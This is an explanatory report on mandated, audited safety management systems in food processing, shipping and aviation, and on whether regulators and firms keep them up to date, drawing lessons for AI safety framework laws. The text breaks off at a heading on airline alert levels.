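# Mandated, audited safety management systems for AI developers, and whether they can be kept up to date

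## What a mandated safety management system is, and four ways it can go stale

A safety management system is the documented set of duties, procedures, checks and corrections a firm uses to find and control its own hazards. Some firms run one by choice, but the law requires them in several dangerous industries, including merchant shipping, airlines, chemicals and offshore oil. The shipping code is international and grew out of the capsizing of the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* in 1987. Laws of this type are called management-based regulation. They require a firm to plan and manage for safety without prescribing the technology or the result.

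Lawmakers have applied the same idea to artificial intelligence (AI). California, New York and Illinois now have statutes that require the largest AI developers to write, follow and revise a safety framework, and Illinois will also require a yearly outside audit from 2028. A safety framework is a developer's published document on how it assesses and limits severe risks from its models. The statutes apply to "frontier developers", firms that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. Older industries have had comparable duties for decades, long enough to show whether firms and regulators keep improving such systems or let them become mere routine.

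### A food plant's plan, from hazard to revision

A federal rule of July 1996 requires American meat and poultry plants, for example, to run a plan based on the "hazard analysis and critical control point" (HACCP) model. The Food Safety and Inspection Service (FSIS), the federal meat inspectorate, explains the method for small firms in its *Guidebook for the Preparation of HACCP Plans* (2021).

At a plant that sells cooked meat, for example, staff draw a flow chart of the process and list the biological, chemical or physical hazards that could enter or grow at each step, such as Salmonella in the raw meat or a metal fragment from a machine. They record whether each hazard is "reasonably likely to occur", meaning that a prudent plant would guard against it given what has happened anywhere in the trade, not only on its own premises. If so, the plant must name a critical control point, a step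 at which it can prevent the hazard, remove it or reduce it to an acceptable level. For Salmonella, that step is usually cooking.

The plant then sets a critical limit, the value that separates control from loss of control. FSIS gives the example of an internal temperature of 155°F (68°C) for 22 seconds, and the plant must have scientific support for the limit it chooses. To monitor the step, an employee might read the temperature every hour, write down the exact figure (a tick or an "OK" is not enough) and initial the entry immediately. If a reading falls short, the plant holds everything it has cooked since the last good reading, which is about an hour's production with hourly checks but a whole shift's with one check per shift. Staff must also find and remove the cause, bring the step back under control, take measures to prevent a repeat, and keep unsafe product off the market.

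A plant may also set itself a stricter target, say 160°F. If readings fall from 163°F to 157°F, the oven is still within the limit, but the staff can see that it is getting closer to breaking it.

The plant checks its own monitoring by calibrating its thermometers, watching the people who take the readings and reviewing their records. Government inspectors also do their own verification. From here on, "audit" means an examination, by someone other than those who do the work, of whether a firm follows its safety management system and whether that system meets the requirements. A plant can pass the first test and fail the second by faithfully following a bad plan. A non-conformity is an audit finding that the firm has failed to meet a requirement, for example because the log has no entries for Tuesday or the hazard analysis leaves out the slicing machine. A missed critical limit is different.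 If the oven reaches only 150°F and the staff catch it, hold the meat and fix the burner, the system has worked.

The last step in the cycle is revision. The federal rule *Validation, Verification, Reassessment* requires a plant to reassess its plan at least once a year and whenever a change could affect the hazard analysis, such as a new supplier, a new recipe, higher volume, different staff or a different kind of customer. If the plan no longer meets the requirements, the plant must modify it immediately. One weakness is that when the yearly review finds no change is needed, the plant must record that it held the review but doesn't have to explain how it reached that conclusion.

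### When a regulator should regulate management

Most safety law is simpler than a mandated safety management system. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) sorts regulation by the stage of a firm's work at which it intervenes. Technology-based rules intervene at the acting stage and specify the equipment or method the firm must use, such as a particular oven. Performance-based rules intervene at the output stage and set a required result, such as a limit on bacteria in the finished product, but leave the method open. Management-based rules intervene at the planning stage and require the firm to study its own hazards and write its own rules, and usually to follow them.

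In their analysis, a government should choose among these based on what it can find out at reasonable cost. If firms are similar and their technology is stable, the regulator can identify one good method and require every firm to use it. If the regulator can cheaply measure the harm or a close proxy for it, it can set a limit and let firms find the least expensive way to meet it. Management-based regulation is most justified where neither is possible, because firms differ from site to site or from year to year and their outputs are hard to measure.

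Food safety meets both conditions. Inspectors cannot see or smell microbes, and laboratory results may arrive after perishable meat has left the plant. Plants also vary greatly. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which oversees juice and fish, observed that no two juice makers share the same sources, techniques and premises. Chemical safety also meets both conditions. The federal workplace rule covered more than 25,000 facilities when Coglianese and Lazer wrote, and an accident is so unlikely in any one year that a regulator learns little from its absence. In both industries, the firm knows things about its own process that an inspector would miss. Coglianese and Lazer do not claim that the approach makes sense only under these conditions, and they note that governments often combine it with the other two. The meat inspectorate, for instance, tested for Salmonella alongside the HACCP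 plans.

### The case for "leashes" on AI

Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Leashes, not guardrails*, apply this reasoning to AI. They use "guardrail" to mean a fixed rule that keeps a technology on a known path. They think AI systems differ too much in purpose, internal design and training data, and developers change them too quickly, for such rules to work. A fixed rule can also fail to prevent the harm it targets. If a regulator bans race as an input, a model may still learn to discriminate from postal codes that correlate with race. Rules about outputs work little better, because the outputs that matter are numerous, hard to define and often impossible for an outsider to monitor.

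Coglianese and Crum compare their alternative to a leash, which gives a dog room to explore but works only while somebody holds the other end. The developer would document what its system is for and how it might fail, test it adversarially, and repeat "plan-do-check-act", the same cycle that HACCP uses. It would have to keep updating the plan to prevent what Coglianese and Crum call "risk management decay". They would still allow fixed rules where a problem is well understood. For example, an AI-assisted car brake can take the same test as any other brake, and a law might require chatbots to respond to requests for self-harm instructions by giving a crisis line.

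This argument concerns AI in general, from cancer screening to delivery robots, and applies only partly to frontier developers. They are a handful of companies that build broadly similar models by broadly similar methods, so at any given moment they are much more alike than 25,000 chemical sites. But Coglianese and Lazer count a sector as uniform only if its technology is also stable over time, and frontier AI clearly isn't. A rule written for one generation of models may not fit the next. The measurement condition holds more firmly. The harms at issue are severe and, as far as anyone can tell, rare, so a regulator who waits to count them has the same difficulty as one who waits to count refinery explosions. The regulator could measure something short of harm, such as a model's score on a test of dangerous knowledge, but Coglianese and Crum expect uniform performance tests to suit general-purpose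 models badly because the models have so many uses.

So this kind of law fits well, but for frontier developers the fit depends mostly on how fast the technology changes. That makes it more important to revise safety plans, because a government that chooses the law for this reason gains little from a plan that is out of date.

### Firms that plan and do not act

An obvious objection to requiring plans is that a firm can write an excellent one and never carry it out. Coglianese and Lazer model the problem as two decisions. The firm first decides whether to plan, at a cost *Cp*, knowing only the expected value, *E(M)*, of its net gain or loss from carrying out the plan. Once it has planned, it learns the actual value, *M*, and decides whether to carry out the plan. The government can set an expected penalty *P1* for not planning and *P2* for planning without carrying out the plan. It can raise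 either expected penalty by detecting more offenders or punishing them more harshly.

Without regulation, a firm plans only if it expects the net benefit of acting on a plan to exceed the cost of planning, and it acts only if that benefit turns out to be positive. Where firms would profit from acting on a plan but would not otherwise make one, the regulator only needs to require planning. Massachusetts did this with its toxic-chemicals law, which requires firms to write a plan but not to follow it (Coglianese and Nash, *Management-Based Strategies*, 2006). Where acting on the plan would lose the firm money, the firm will do so only if the penalty for not acting is larger than the loss. Coglianese and Lazer think the most common case is the hardest, in which firms have too little reason either to plan or to act and the regulator must enforce both.

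Enforcing only the second step can discourage firms from looking for hazards. Suppose a firm sees a 10% chance that a study of its own process will uncover a change worth $1 million to it. The study's expected value is $100,000. If there is also a 10% chance that the study will uncover a hazard that the regulator will make the firm fix for $2 million, the expected value drops to minus $100,000, and the firm is better off not doing the study. An AI developer that must act on whatever dangers its tests reveal has the same reason to test lightly, unless the law also requires it to look for dangers and somebody can judge how thoroughly it looked.

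The first years of HACCP suggest that the worry was justified. Coglianese and Lazer report that three years into the fish programme, a majority of processors still had plans that fell short of the rule. In 2000–01 the Department of Agriculture made in-depth reviews of 47 meat and poultry plants and found significant violations in 44, in 42 of them because the hazard analysis was incomplete. The 47 were less than 1% of the plants under inspection, so the result can't be extended to the whole industry. But these plants had government inspectors on site all the time, who could judge whether a plant followed its plan but mostly lacked the training to judge whether the plan was any good.

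Yet contamination fell over the same period. Salmonella prevalence dropped by roughly 10 to 60% from its earlier level, depending on the product, and infections from the seven bacteria that federal health officials track fell by 23% between 1996 and 2001. Incomplete plans may have helped, but Coglianese and Lazer point out that these before-and-after figures do not control for other causes.

They also point out that the conditions that stop a government from prescribing a technology or measuring a result tend to stop it from recognising good management too, a difficulty that better funding would not remove. Coglianese and Crum accept much of this. They expect that without continuing oversight firms will slip into "pro forma" compliance, and conclude that the law must provide for audits and for the information auditors need. Coglianese and Nash are more sceptical. In *Management-Based Strategies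 for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*, a synthesis of a Harvard workshop, they found that such strategies can bring real environmental improvement but are unlikely to do so reliably enough to be society's main protection.

### Who can update what

Talk of keeping a safety regime "up to date" runs together three separate things, which different people control.

The firm writes and maintains its own plan. An American meat plant can rewrite its HACCP plan without prior approval, although inspectors may later find fault with it. Some governments keep some control over these plans. Canada, for example, required fish processors to get approval before putting a plan into effect. For an AI developer, the equivalent document is the safety framework.

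Audit criteria are the tests an auditor uses to decide whether a plan and its execution are good enough. Whoever instructs the auditors controls the criteria, and that may be a government inspectorate or a private standards body. If neither has written any, the auditor and the client decide between themselves what is good enough. FSIS shapes the criteria for meat plants through guidance and through directives to its inspectors, and it can revise both without changing the law. It can also leave gaps. Congress's auditors found in 2002 that inspectors were not recording repeat violations consistently, partly because the Department of Agriculture had never defined what counted as one.

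The legal requirement is the text of the statute or regulation. Only a legislature can change a statute, and only the agency with delegated power can change a rule, normally after a formal procedure. Such changes can be rare. The rule on reassessing HACCP plans dates from 1996, and the text in force in August 2026 has been amended once, in May 2012. That amendment added a duty to keep a record of each reassessment. The Code of Federal Regulations (2012), printed as the rules stood that January, contains the duty to modify an inadequate plan but not the duty to keep records of reassessments.

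Slow review by a regulator can hold back firms that could update their plans quickly. Officials in the two largest meat inspection offices estimated in 2002 that they would need up to five more years to review all the plans in their districts. Coglianese and Lazer thought firms would probably either be stuck with their existing plans until the regulator could review new ones, or change their plans and operate for years on versions that no regulator had read.

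### Four kinds of stagnation, and the evidence for each

Stagnation here means any of four failures. The simplest is that the firm stops revising its plan. Comparing dated versions of the plan with a record of changes in the plant can show this. If the owner has bought new machinery and doubled production, but the hazard analysis has the same wording as five years ago, revision has stopped. A series of yearly reviews that all conclude "no change" is weaker evidence, because a stable process may not need any changes. American meat plants also do not have to give reasons for that conclusion, so an outsider cannot tell whether someone reviewed the plan carefully or just signed it.

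A plan can also be current while staff do something else. The firm's own records can't settle whether this is happening, because an employee who skips a temperature check can still fill in the form. An auditor has to compare the log with evidence that the people filling it in do not control, such as an automatic recorder, an unannounced visit or a conversation with the night shift. The FDA's early fish inspections were poorly suited to this. Inspectors came once a year and examined one product line, and in about half of the visits that line was not running, so they read paperwork instead.

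A third possibility is that firms keep planning, but their planning reduces harm less over time. Researchers have looked for this pattern under state toxic-chemical planning laws. Detecting it requires many years of data on a lagging indicator (a count of harm that has already happened, such as illnesses, accidents or leaks) and a comparison with similar firms the law doesn't cover. The 23% fall in food-borne infections covers five years and has no comparison group, so it could not show whether an early gain lasted.

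Finally, the regulator's requirements may stay fixed while the hazard changes. A rule's age alone does not show that this has happened. The reassessment rule for meat plants has barely changed in thirty years, but its wording is general enough to cover a microbe that nobody had heard of in 1996. Better evidence would be a series of accidents at firms that had passed their audits, from causes the requirements do not mention.

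In trades where disasters are rare, safeguards can decay for years without causing an accident, so lagging indicators may not reveal the decay. Safety engineers therefore also use leading indicators, which measure the condition of safeguards or hazards before harm occurs, such as overdue maintenance or the share of oven readings between 155°F and 160°F. An alert level is a value of an indicator, set in advance, at which someone must investigate or act. The plant's 160°F target becomes an alert level if the manager has ruled that any lower reading requires an inspection of the oven.

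That would get the oven repaired but leave the plan, the audit criteria and the law unchanged. Indicator-based revision ties review or change of the safety requirements themselves to a measured quantity. For example, a set number of readings below 160°F in a month might require the plant to review its hazard analysis, and a set number across the industry might require FSIS to review its cooking guidance. The American rule requires reassessment on a schedule and after known changes in the plant, but sets no such number.

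## Shipping: the International Safety Management Code

The International Safety Management (ISM) Code has required merchant ships to operate under safety management systems since 1998. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, wrote the code after a series of disasters caused partly by management failures in company offices.

On 6 March 1987 the *Herald of Free Enterprise* left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge with its bow doors open, took in water and capsized, killing 193 people. The crewman who should have closed the doors was asleep, no officer checked them, and the captain could not see them from the bridge. The British inquiry also blamed the managers ashore, who had turned down captains' requests for a warning light. Three years later, a fire killed 159 people on the *Scandinavian Star*, a ferry that its owners had rushed into service with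 a new crew. Maritime law at the time dealt mostly with hulls, equipment and crew qualifications, and contained little about the firm that set the timetable and paid for repairs.

IMO issued voluntary guidelines in 1989 and adopted the Code in November 1993. The Code became mandatory on 1 July 1998, when a new chapter of SOLAS, the main treaty on safety at sea, came into force. It applied first to passenger ships, tankers and bulk carriers, and from 2002 to most other cargo ships.

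### Two certificates and a second check in port

The Code places its duties on "the company", meaning the shipowner or a manager who has taken over responsibility for running the ship. The company must write a safety management system that covers its ships and offices. It must identify the risks of its operations, set procedures for work on board, prepare for emergencies and maintain the ships. It must appoint a "designated person ashore", who monitors safety and can go directly to top management. It must also state in writing that the captain may override the system in a crisis.

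The Code also requires a cycle of correction much like the one in a meat plant. If the crew find that the emergency generator won't start, they report it to the company, which has to repair the generator, find out why it failed and, if the maintenance schedule was at fault, change it. The company must also audit itself and periodically evaluate whether the whole system works. The Code lets the company choose the generator and how often to test it, unless other rules prescribe them.

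The flag state, the country where the ship is registered, enforces all this through two certificates. The company receives a Document of Compliance after an audit of its offices and is audited again every year. Each ship receives a Safety Management Certificate after an audit on board and is audited again about two and a half years later. Both certificates last up to five years.

Most flag states delegate this work to "recognized organizations", according to IMO's *Study on the effectiveness and effective implementation of the International Safety Management* (2024). These are mostly classification societies, private bodies that also inspect hulls and machinery. One flag state told the researchers that its fleet was too large and scattered for a government office to audit. The shipping company normally pays the society for the audit.

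The second check is port state control, in which inspectors from the countries where ships call can board a foreign ship, record deficiencies and detain the ship until the company fixes them. An inspection gives only a snapshot, because the ship may be sailing in six hours. It also works better for equipment than for management. An inspector who detains a ship because its lifeboat engine won't start can come back and check that it works. But one inspector said that after a detention over safety management, he receives a document stating that an extra audit has taken place and has to take it on trust.

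### The 2024 study and its accident reports

The IMO study is the broadest examination of the Code so far. The organisation's secretariat commissioned it from a panel of four experts led by Michelle Grech of the Australian Maritime Safety Authority, and the conclusions are the panel's own. The panel invited 51 people to be interviewed and spoke to 30, from flag states, shipping companies, port inspectorates, seafarers' bodies and elsewhere. It drew on a survey of 1,501 working seafarers, of whom 273 answered an open question about what to improve. It also collected audit results from six recognized organizations and one flag state for 2019–2023, port inspection data for 2013–2023, and 65 accident investigations.

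In 53 of the 65 accident reports, the safety management system was a contributing factor. Crews had not followed written procedures in 26 cases, risk assessment or analysis was missing in 22, and there was no written procedure in 11. In one case, the company required officers to control access to the key of an alarm that sounds if the officer on watch stops responding. The crew left the key in the alarm, so anyone could switch it off, and the officers recorded every day that the alarm was on. The investigators thought these entries were a paper exercise.

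These figures cannot show how often bad safety management causes accidents. The panel chose reports that already mentioned the Code or a safety management system in the summary or the lessons learned, so a high share was almost certain. The panel also made no comparison with ships that had no accident, some of which may have had equally poor systems.

Two analysts with seafaring backgrounds then judged whether an inspection or audit before the accident could have found the fault. They answered yes for 37 of the 65 cases and "maybe" or "probably" for another 13. They knew an accident had followed, which makes a fault look easier to spot, and the panel accepts that other analysts might have judged differently. But many of the faults were ordinary, such as a missing checklist item or two documents that contradicted each other, and an auditor with enough time could have found those.

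### The same Code, very different audits

Audit results should show how well companies follow the Code. Five recognized organizations and the flag state gave the IMO panel enough data to calculate how often audits found at least one non-conformity. The panel kept their names secret.

| Source of data, 2019–2023 | Company audits | With a non-conformity | Ship audits | With a non-conformity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
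| Organization A | 3,980 | 9.1% | 18,800 | 9.2% |
| Organization B | 895 | 50.1% | 7,715 | 45.8% |
| Organization C | 3,585 | 19.2% | 14,641 | 22.5% |
| Organization D | 2,617 | 21.4% | 8,090 | 20.3% |
| Organization F | 5,063 | 26.1% | 21,696 | 24.2% |
| Flag state (eight organizations) | 1,794 | 30.2% | 5,579 | 25.1% |

An audit by organization B was about five times as likely to produce a finding as an audit by organization A. Part of the gap may exist because B certifies older ships or weaker companies, which the panel's figures do not adjust for. Part may also exist because the organizations differ in which faults they record as "observations", a milder category that the panel left out. But within each organization, the rates for offices and ships are similar, although auditing an office is very different from auditing a ship. This suggests that each organization's own auditing practices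 affect its rate of findings, though generally weak or strong clients could produce the same pattern.

The panel's interviews with people in the trade also suggested that strictness varies. Most groups described inconsistency between individual auditors and between organizations. One company said that its ships and offices had passed flag-state audits with no findings, and that weeks later a port inspector or an oil company had found twenty. Some flag states require auditors to watch an emergency drill, but many do not. For a 2015 paper that the panel cites, Batalden and Sydnes interviewed 18 people in the offshore supply trade. They found that auditors mostly checked documents, usually while the ship was in port, where they could see little of its normal work. Some companies then shaped their systems to suit the audit.

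Recognized organizations do raise "major" non-conformities, the grade for a serious threat to safety or a serious breakdown of the system, but rarely. Five organizations together raised 1,649 in five years, which made up about 6% of the findings on ships and under 3% of those in company offices. A flag-state official went too far in complaining to the panel that he had yet to see a recognized organization raise one.

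A regulator therefore can't treat the number of findings as a simple measure of safety, because a low number may reflect a safe fleet or a lenient auditor. Companies that use it this way can make things worse. An employee of one recognized organization said some firms set a target of zero non-conformities, which leads their captains to fight every finding.

### What port inspectors recorded

Port inspectors do not work for the company or its flag state, so their records are a useful comparison. The IMO panel used data from the Tokyo Memorandum of Understanding, an agreement under which 22 authorities in the Asia-Pacific region inspect foreign ships. Of the inspections that found a fault in safety management, 24.8% ended in detention in 2013 and 37.6% in 2023.

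The number of these detentions nevertheless fell, from 577 in 2013 to 447 in 2023. The share rose because inspections that found such faults fell faster, from 2,329 to 1,190, while total inspections stayed at about 31,000. An inspection in 2023 was therefore less likely than one in 2013 to end in a detention with a safety management fault (1.4% against 1.9%).

The share also rose suddenly, from between 23% and 27% every year up to 2021 to 36.2% in 2022. A category for faults in several parts of the Code at once first appears in the records that same year, with 382 entries. Inspectors may have started to reserve safety management faults for ships with several serious problems. If so, the percentage rose because they changed what they recorded, not necessarily because the ships got worse.

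This may also explain why the study gives 1,190 as both the number of inspections that found safety management faults in 2023 and the number of faults found. The separate breakdown by type of fault also adds up to 1,190, which suggests that the match is not a copying error. Inspectors recorded 1.33 faults per such inspection in 2013, 1.04 in 2020 and exactly one in 2023, so they seem to have moved gradually towards a single entry per inspection. The fall in recorded faults from 3,100 to 1,190 therefore exaggerates the improvement. The number of inspections with at least one fault is a better guide, and it fell by about half.

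### Fewer lost ships, more reported casualties

If the Code works, fewer ships should sink. Thirty years ago, the world lost about 200 ships of more than 100 gross tons each year, according to figures from the insurer Allianz that the IMO panel quotes. In 2023 it lost 26, the lowest number on record. But reported serious casualties, which include collisions, groundings, fires and engine failures, rose by 6%, from 2,773 in 2014 to 2,951 in 2023.

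Neither series is adjusted for growth in the fleet. Because the number of ships rose, losses per ship fell more steeply than total losses. The fleet grew by more than 6% between 2014 and 2023, so casualties per ship probably fell slightly even though total casualties rose.

Reporting affects the two series differently. A sunken ship is hard to hide, but a company can easily leave a two-hour engine failure unreported. Satellite tracking has made such events easier to detect, and the Code requires crews to report accidents to the company. A successful safety management system could therefore raise the number of reported casualties while making ships safer. The figures don't show how much of the 6% comes from better reporting.

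Ships have also improved for reasons unrelated to the Code. They have satellite navigation and electronic charts, newer tankers have double hulls, and port inspections have become more systematic. These changes may have prevented many losses. They may also have turned some losses into lesser casualties, so losses can fall while casualties rise. For example, a tanker that runs aground is more likely to float off and be recorded as a grounding if it has a double hull.

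The Code applied to almost the whole world fleet within four years, so there is no large group of similar ships without it for comparison. Most earlier studies that the panel reviewed were inconclusive about the Code's effects, and Thomas's 2011 review across several industries tied success to how much effort everyone involved puts in. The record on deaths and injuries at work is less encouraging. The ship managers' association InterManager saw no noticeable decrease between 2013 and 2023 in deaths and injuries from falls, enclosed spaces and lifeboats. The Code's procedures should reduce these accidents, which stronger hulls do little to prevent.

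### Twenty years of complaints about paper

There is stronger evidence that written procedures have diverged from practice. Phil Anderson's 2003 book on the Code described excessive paperwork, irrelevant checklists and crews who had little part in writing the procedures. IMO's own assessment in 2005 recognised the burden of paperwork but made no concrete recommendations. Researchers in Finland reported the same problem in 2012. Bjarne Vandeskog studied eight ships over two and a half years and wrote in 2015 of a "legitimacy crisis", because most participating seafarers had a negative view of their ship's system and many saw it as an imposition.

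In the survey that the IMO panel used, conducted from October 2023 to January 2024, 27.5% of the 273 people who answered the open question still complained of too much paperwork. One seafarer asked how a 29-page form could help a newcomer get to know the ship. These answers may not represent the views of the world's seafarers, because nearly all the respondents were officers, they had chosen to answer, and the question asked what needed improvement. But their complaint closely matches Anderson's from twenty years earlier.

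For a 2012 paper, Syamantak Bhattacharya studied two tanker companies and interviewed managers ashore and crews at sea. The managers thought their systems were robust. The seafarers said their own skill and experience kept them safe, and that the procedures were generic and did not fit their ships. The managers had given them little chance to take part in managing safety. Two companies can't represent a whole industry, but they show how a manager can sincerely believe in a system the crew do not use. Reports from the ship would normally correct that belief, but seafarers have reasons not to send them. In the recent survey, some described being blamed for faults, and one said the office had told the crew to rewrite reports that pointed to a lack of support from shore.

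Records of working hours give a rare measure of the gap. A 2024 paper by Bhatia, Grech and colleagues compared an inspection campaign on hours of work and rest with a survey of 4,860 seafarers. Port inspectors found at least 90% compliance with the rules, but the rate in the seafarers' answers was between 11.7% and 16.1%. Seafarers may overstate breaches to draw attention to their workload, and the two exercises did not measure exactly the same thing. Still, a gap this wide is hard to explain without false records, and 14 people in the panel's survey described falsifying them.

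Companies also appear not to keep their systems up to date. One recognized organization told the panel that many companies still use systems designed in the late twentieth century. Faults in reporting and analysing problems, or in the company's review of its own system, made up 26.4% of the non-conformities that five organizations found in company offices. New systems can have the same weakness. The Maritime Authority of the Cayman Islands' *ISM Safety Management System Reviews* (2026), a guidance note to shipowners, describes submissions full of vague, "mirrored" statements where the registry expected clear processes.

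### The case that the Code has helped

Many of the same people think the Code has made shipping safer. Most of the groups the IMO panel interviewed said it had raised safety standards and made companies accountable for what happens on board. One company recalled that before the Code, offices ashore took little responsibility for events at sea. Another liked that somebody now audits the managers, who have more influence over a ship's safety than anyone else. Nine seafarers praised the Code in the survey, although the question asked only about problems, and one wrote that it had greatly improved work and life on board.

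Most of the Finnish researchers' participants emphasised better cooperation between ship and shore and more awareness of safety, but they also complained about bureaucracy. Both can be true of the same company, which may start to take safety seriously because of the Code and later overload its crews with paperwork to prove it.

In a 2016 study of 163 Greek shipping companies, Pantouvakis and Karakasnaki reported that those also certified to ISO 9001, a voluntary quality standard with more detailed requirements for continuous improvement, did better on measures of the Code's effectiveness. This suggests that the way a company runs its system matters. The standard itself may have helped, but well-run companies are also more likely to seek a second certificate.

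Almklov and Lamvik went further in 2018, arguing that the Code at first raised safety standards but had since become less effective. Owners have moved ships to other flags, outsourced crewing and maintenance, and set up complex ownership structures, perhaps partly to escape regulation. Flag states want to enforce the rules but also to keep a large fleet on their registers, so some may have become lenient. Several of the panel's interviewees described owners who shop for the flag that will accept the smallest crew.

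The mechanism is plausible, but the outcome figures neither confirm nor rule out a fading effect. Losses fell throughout the period, but improvements in navigation and ship design could have kept them falling even if the Code's contribution shrank. To separate these effects, researchers would need to compare ships of similar age and type under strict and lenient flags over many years.

### Why oil companies built their own scheme

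Some customers stopped relying on the certificates. A company that charters a tanker also faces consequences if the ship spills its cargo, but the certificate does little to help the company choose between ships. An excellent operator gets the same certificate as one that barely passed.

In 2004 the Oil Companies International Marine Forum launched Tanker Management and Self Assessment (TMSA), in which tanker operators rate themselves at one of four stages in each area of management, such as maintenance or navigation. Each stage requires more than the one before, so operators can see what they must do to reach the next. Oil companies can read the ratings when they choose ships, and can send people to check them.

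The IMO panel's review of the literature gives two reasons for the scheme. Charterers lacked confidence in the Code's certification, and they thought shipping companies did too little to meet its requirement for continuous improvement and mostly reacted to events. The panel draws this account largely from two master's theses and a conference paper, so it is weak evidence of what the oil companies thought. But the account is consistent with the scheme's design, since a graded scale gives an operator that already meets the minimum a commercial reason to improve.

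Almklov and Lamvik suggest that some companies now exceed the legal requirements, and that the pressure to do so may come more from customers than from regulators. This pressure depends on customers who can refuse a ship and have a lot to lose from an accident, which other parts of shipping may not have. A graded scheme also doesn't guarantee that the crew believe in the system. The two companies Bhattacharya studied ran tankers, the trade oil companies watch most closely, and he published eight years after the scheme began.

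### How IMO is revising the rules

IMO made only limited amendments to the Code in the 31 years between its adoption and the 2024 study. As with the rule for meat plants, that alone does not show the requirements are out of date. The Maritime Authority of the Cayman Islands, for instance, now expects companies to include cyber security in their risk assessments. Some companies want the text left unchanged. One told the IMO panel that reopening the Code would tempt governments to add prescriptive rules and weaken companies' ownership of their risk assessments.

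Other parts of the Code have aged less well. It is written for a company that runs its own ships from one head office. Today a manager may hold the certificate while the owner controls the budget, one contractor hires the crew and another handles maintenance. A flag-state official described audits in which the safety manager had no access to the technical files or the crewing documents, because they belonged to someone else. The Code also has no section on managing changes such as a new owner or new equipment.

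The panel recommended that IMO amend the Code so that it defines "company" to reflect modern structures, covers management of change, and gives top managers a clearer responsibility. It also recommended new guidelines with minimum audit times, ship audits done on board except in exceptional circumstances, drills that auditors watch, and performance indicators that companies set for themselves.

So far, IMO has acted on the guidelines. In June 2025, its Maritime Safety Committee agreed to a comprehensive revision of the guidelines for flag states and for companies, and to more consistent enforcement of the Code (IMO, *MSC 110th session*). The work will take account of the panel's recommendations and will also cover violence and harassment at sea, according to the trade report *IMO targets fatigue and harassment in ISM Code overhaul*. The subcommittee in charge began the revision at its session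 of 20–24 July 2026 (DNV, *IMO III 12*, 2026), and the target for finishing it is 2028 (ABS, *Brief*, 2026).

Work on remote audits has proceeded separately and somewhat faster. Auditors turned to them during the COVID-19 pandemic, and most of the groups the panel interviewed objected to their continued use. According to Lloyd's Register's *LR III 10 Summary Report* (2024), the same subcommittee agreed in July 2024 that interim, initial, renewal and additional audits of companies should be in person, with one exception for adding a new type of ship. It expected IMO's assembly to adopt the guidance in December 2025. The list of in-person audits does not mention the yearly audits between renewals.

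In 2023, Norway proposed a comprehensive review of both the Code and its guidelines. If IMO keeps to its timetable, new guidelines will arrive five years after that proposal and 23 years after IMO acknowledged the paperwork problem in its own assessment. The decisions of 2025 and 2026 do not change the text of the Code.

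## Aviation: safety management at airlines and manufacturers

Aviation law gives safety management duties to governments as well as firms. Airlines, airports and aircraft manufacturers must run safety management systems, as shipping companies do, and each government must run a national safety programme that includes overseeing them. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for aviation, sets out both duties in Annex 19 to the treaty on international civil aviation. According to ICAO's *SARPs Standards and Recommended Practices*, its Council adopted the annex in February 2013, with effect from that November, and drew most of it from provisions in six older annexes.

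### The firm's system and the state's programme

The firm's system has four components: safety policy and objectives, safety risk management, safety assurance, and safety promotion. Suppose an airline wants to fly to a new airport in the mountains. Its safety policy names the senior manager who is accountable for safety and has the final say over the airline's operations. Under risk management, before the first flight, staff study hazards such as sudden winds on the approach and choose precautions such as extra pilot training. Under safety assurance, they count how often crews come in too fast, audit whether pilots took the training, and repeat the hazard study if the airline switches to a larger aircraft. Safety promotion means training staff and telling them what the airline has learned.

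The state's programme has the same four components on a national scale. The government passes the laws and pays the inspectors, looks for hazards that no single firm would notice, checks on the firms, and passes on what it learns. If the flight paths of two airports cross dangerously, for example, the problem may not show up in either airport's records.

The 2013 edition of ICAO's *Safety Management Manual (SMM)* gives regulators a sample checklist for first assessing a firm's safety management system. It has 85 questions at three levels. Most first-level questions are about whether a document, procedure or post exists, while more of the higher-level ones are about whether anybody uses and reviews it. The pass mark is 45% "yes" answers in the first year, 65% in the second and 85% from the third.

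ICAO filled in the form for an invented firm. The firm has a written safety policy but no evidence that its employees have heard of it. It tracks safety indicators but has no procedure for acting when one crosses its alert level. It gets a "yes" on 23 of the 34 first-level questions and on 2 of the 21 third-level questions that apply to it, so it fails. A firm with a "yes" on every first-level question and on none of the others would score about 40%, so even in the first year it needs a few "yes" answers at the higher levels to pass.

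In June 2025 ICAO's Council adopted a second amendment to Annex 19, which will apply from 26 November 2026. Most of it concerns governments. According to ICAO's *Amendment 2 to Annex 19* (2026), they will have to assess firms' systems periodically and monitor the firms' safety performance, whereas until now ICAO had only recommended that they periodically review each firm's performance. They will also have to direct inspections towards the areas of greatest concern and write a policy on when a firm may resolve a safety problem internally. Any government whose rules will differ must notify ICAO before 26 October 2026, under ICAO's *Adoption of Amendment 2 to Annex 19* (2025).

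The amendment also recommends that governments periodically review whether more parts of the industry need safety management systems. Such a review would examine the requirements themselves, but the amendment doesn't tie it to any indicator.

### The American rule and its extension in 2024

The United States applies Annex 19's requirements for firms through its aviation regulations (14 CFR Part 5). The rule has covered airlines since 2018, according to Vertical Mag's *FAA issues final rule mandating SMS for part 135 operators* (2024). On 26 April 2024 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) extended it to charter and commuter operators, commercial air tours and certain manufacturers, effective 28 May 2024. The National Business Aviation Association counted almost 1,850 charter and commuter operators and more than 700 air-tour providers newly covered by the rule (NBAA, 2024).

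According to AEA's *FAA expands applicability and revises SMS*, a summary for the aviation electronics trade, the rule covers manufacturers that build a product to an approved design they own or license, and firms that license their approved designs to other builders. The FAA's *SMS for Design and Manufacturing Organizations* gives the reasons for the rule, which include a mandate from Congress, recommendations from accident investigators and closer alignment with Annex 19. The annex had covered firms that design or build aircraft since November 2013, more than ten years before the US rule. An amendment that applied from November 2019 added the designers and makers of engines and propellers, according to *ICAO Annex 19, Safety Management*.

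Charter and commuter operators have until 28 May 2027 to send the FAA a declaration of compliance. The National Air Transportation Association's *Member Update* warns them that they must have their safety management systems running before they sign it.

Airlines that already had a system had to revise it to meet the new text, but according to the FAA's *Significant Part 5 Changes*, they do not need the agency to accept the system or the revisions. This avoids the bottleneck in the food industry, where plants could wait years for a regulator to read a changed plan. It also means an airline can run for some time on a version that no inspector has examined, so the new ICAO duty to assess firms' systems periodically matters more. The FAA's *Part 5 FAQ* (June 2025) still describes the 2024 changes as the new ones.

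### How an airline sets its alert levels

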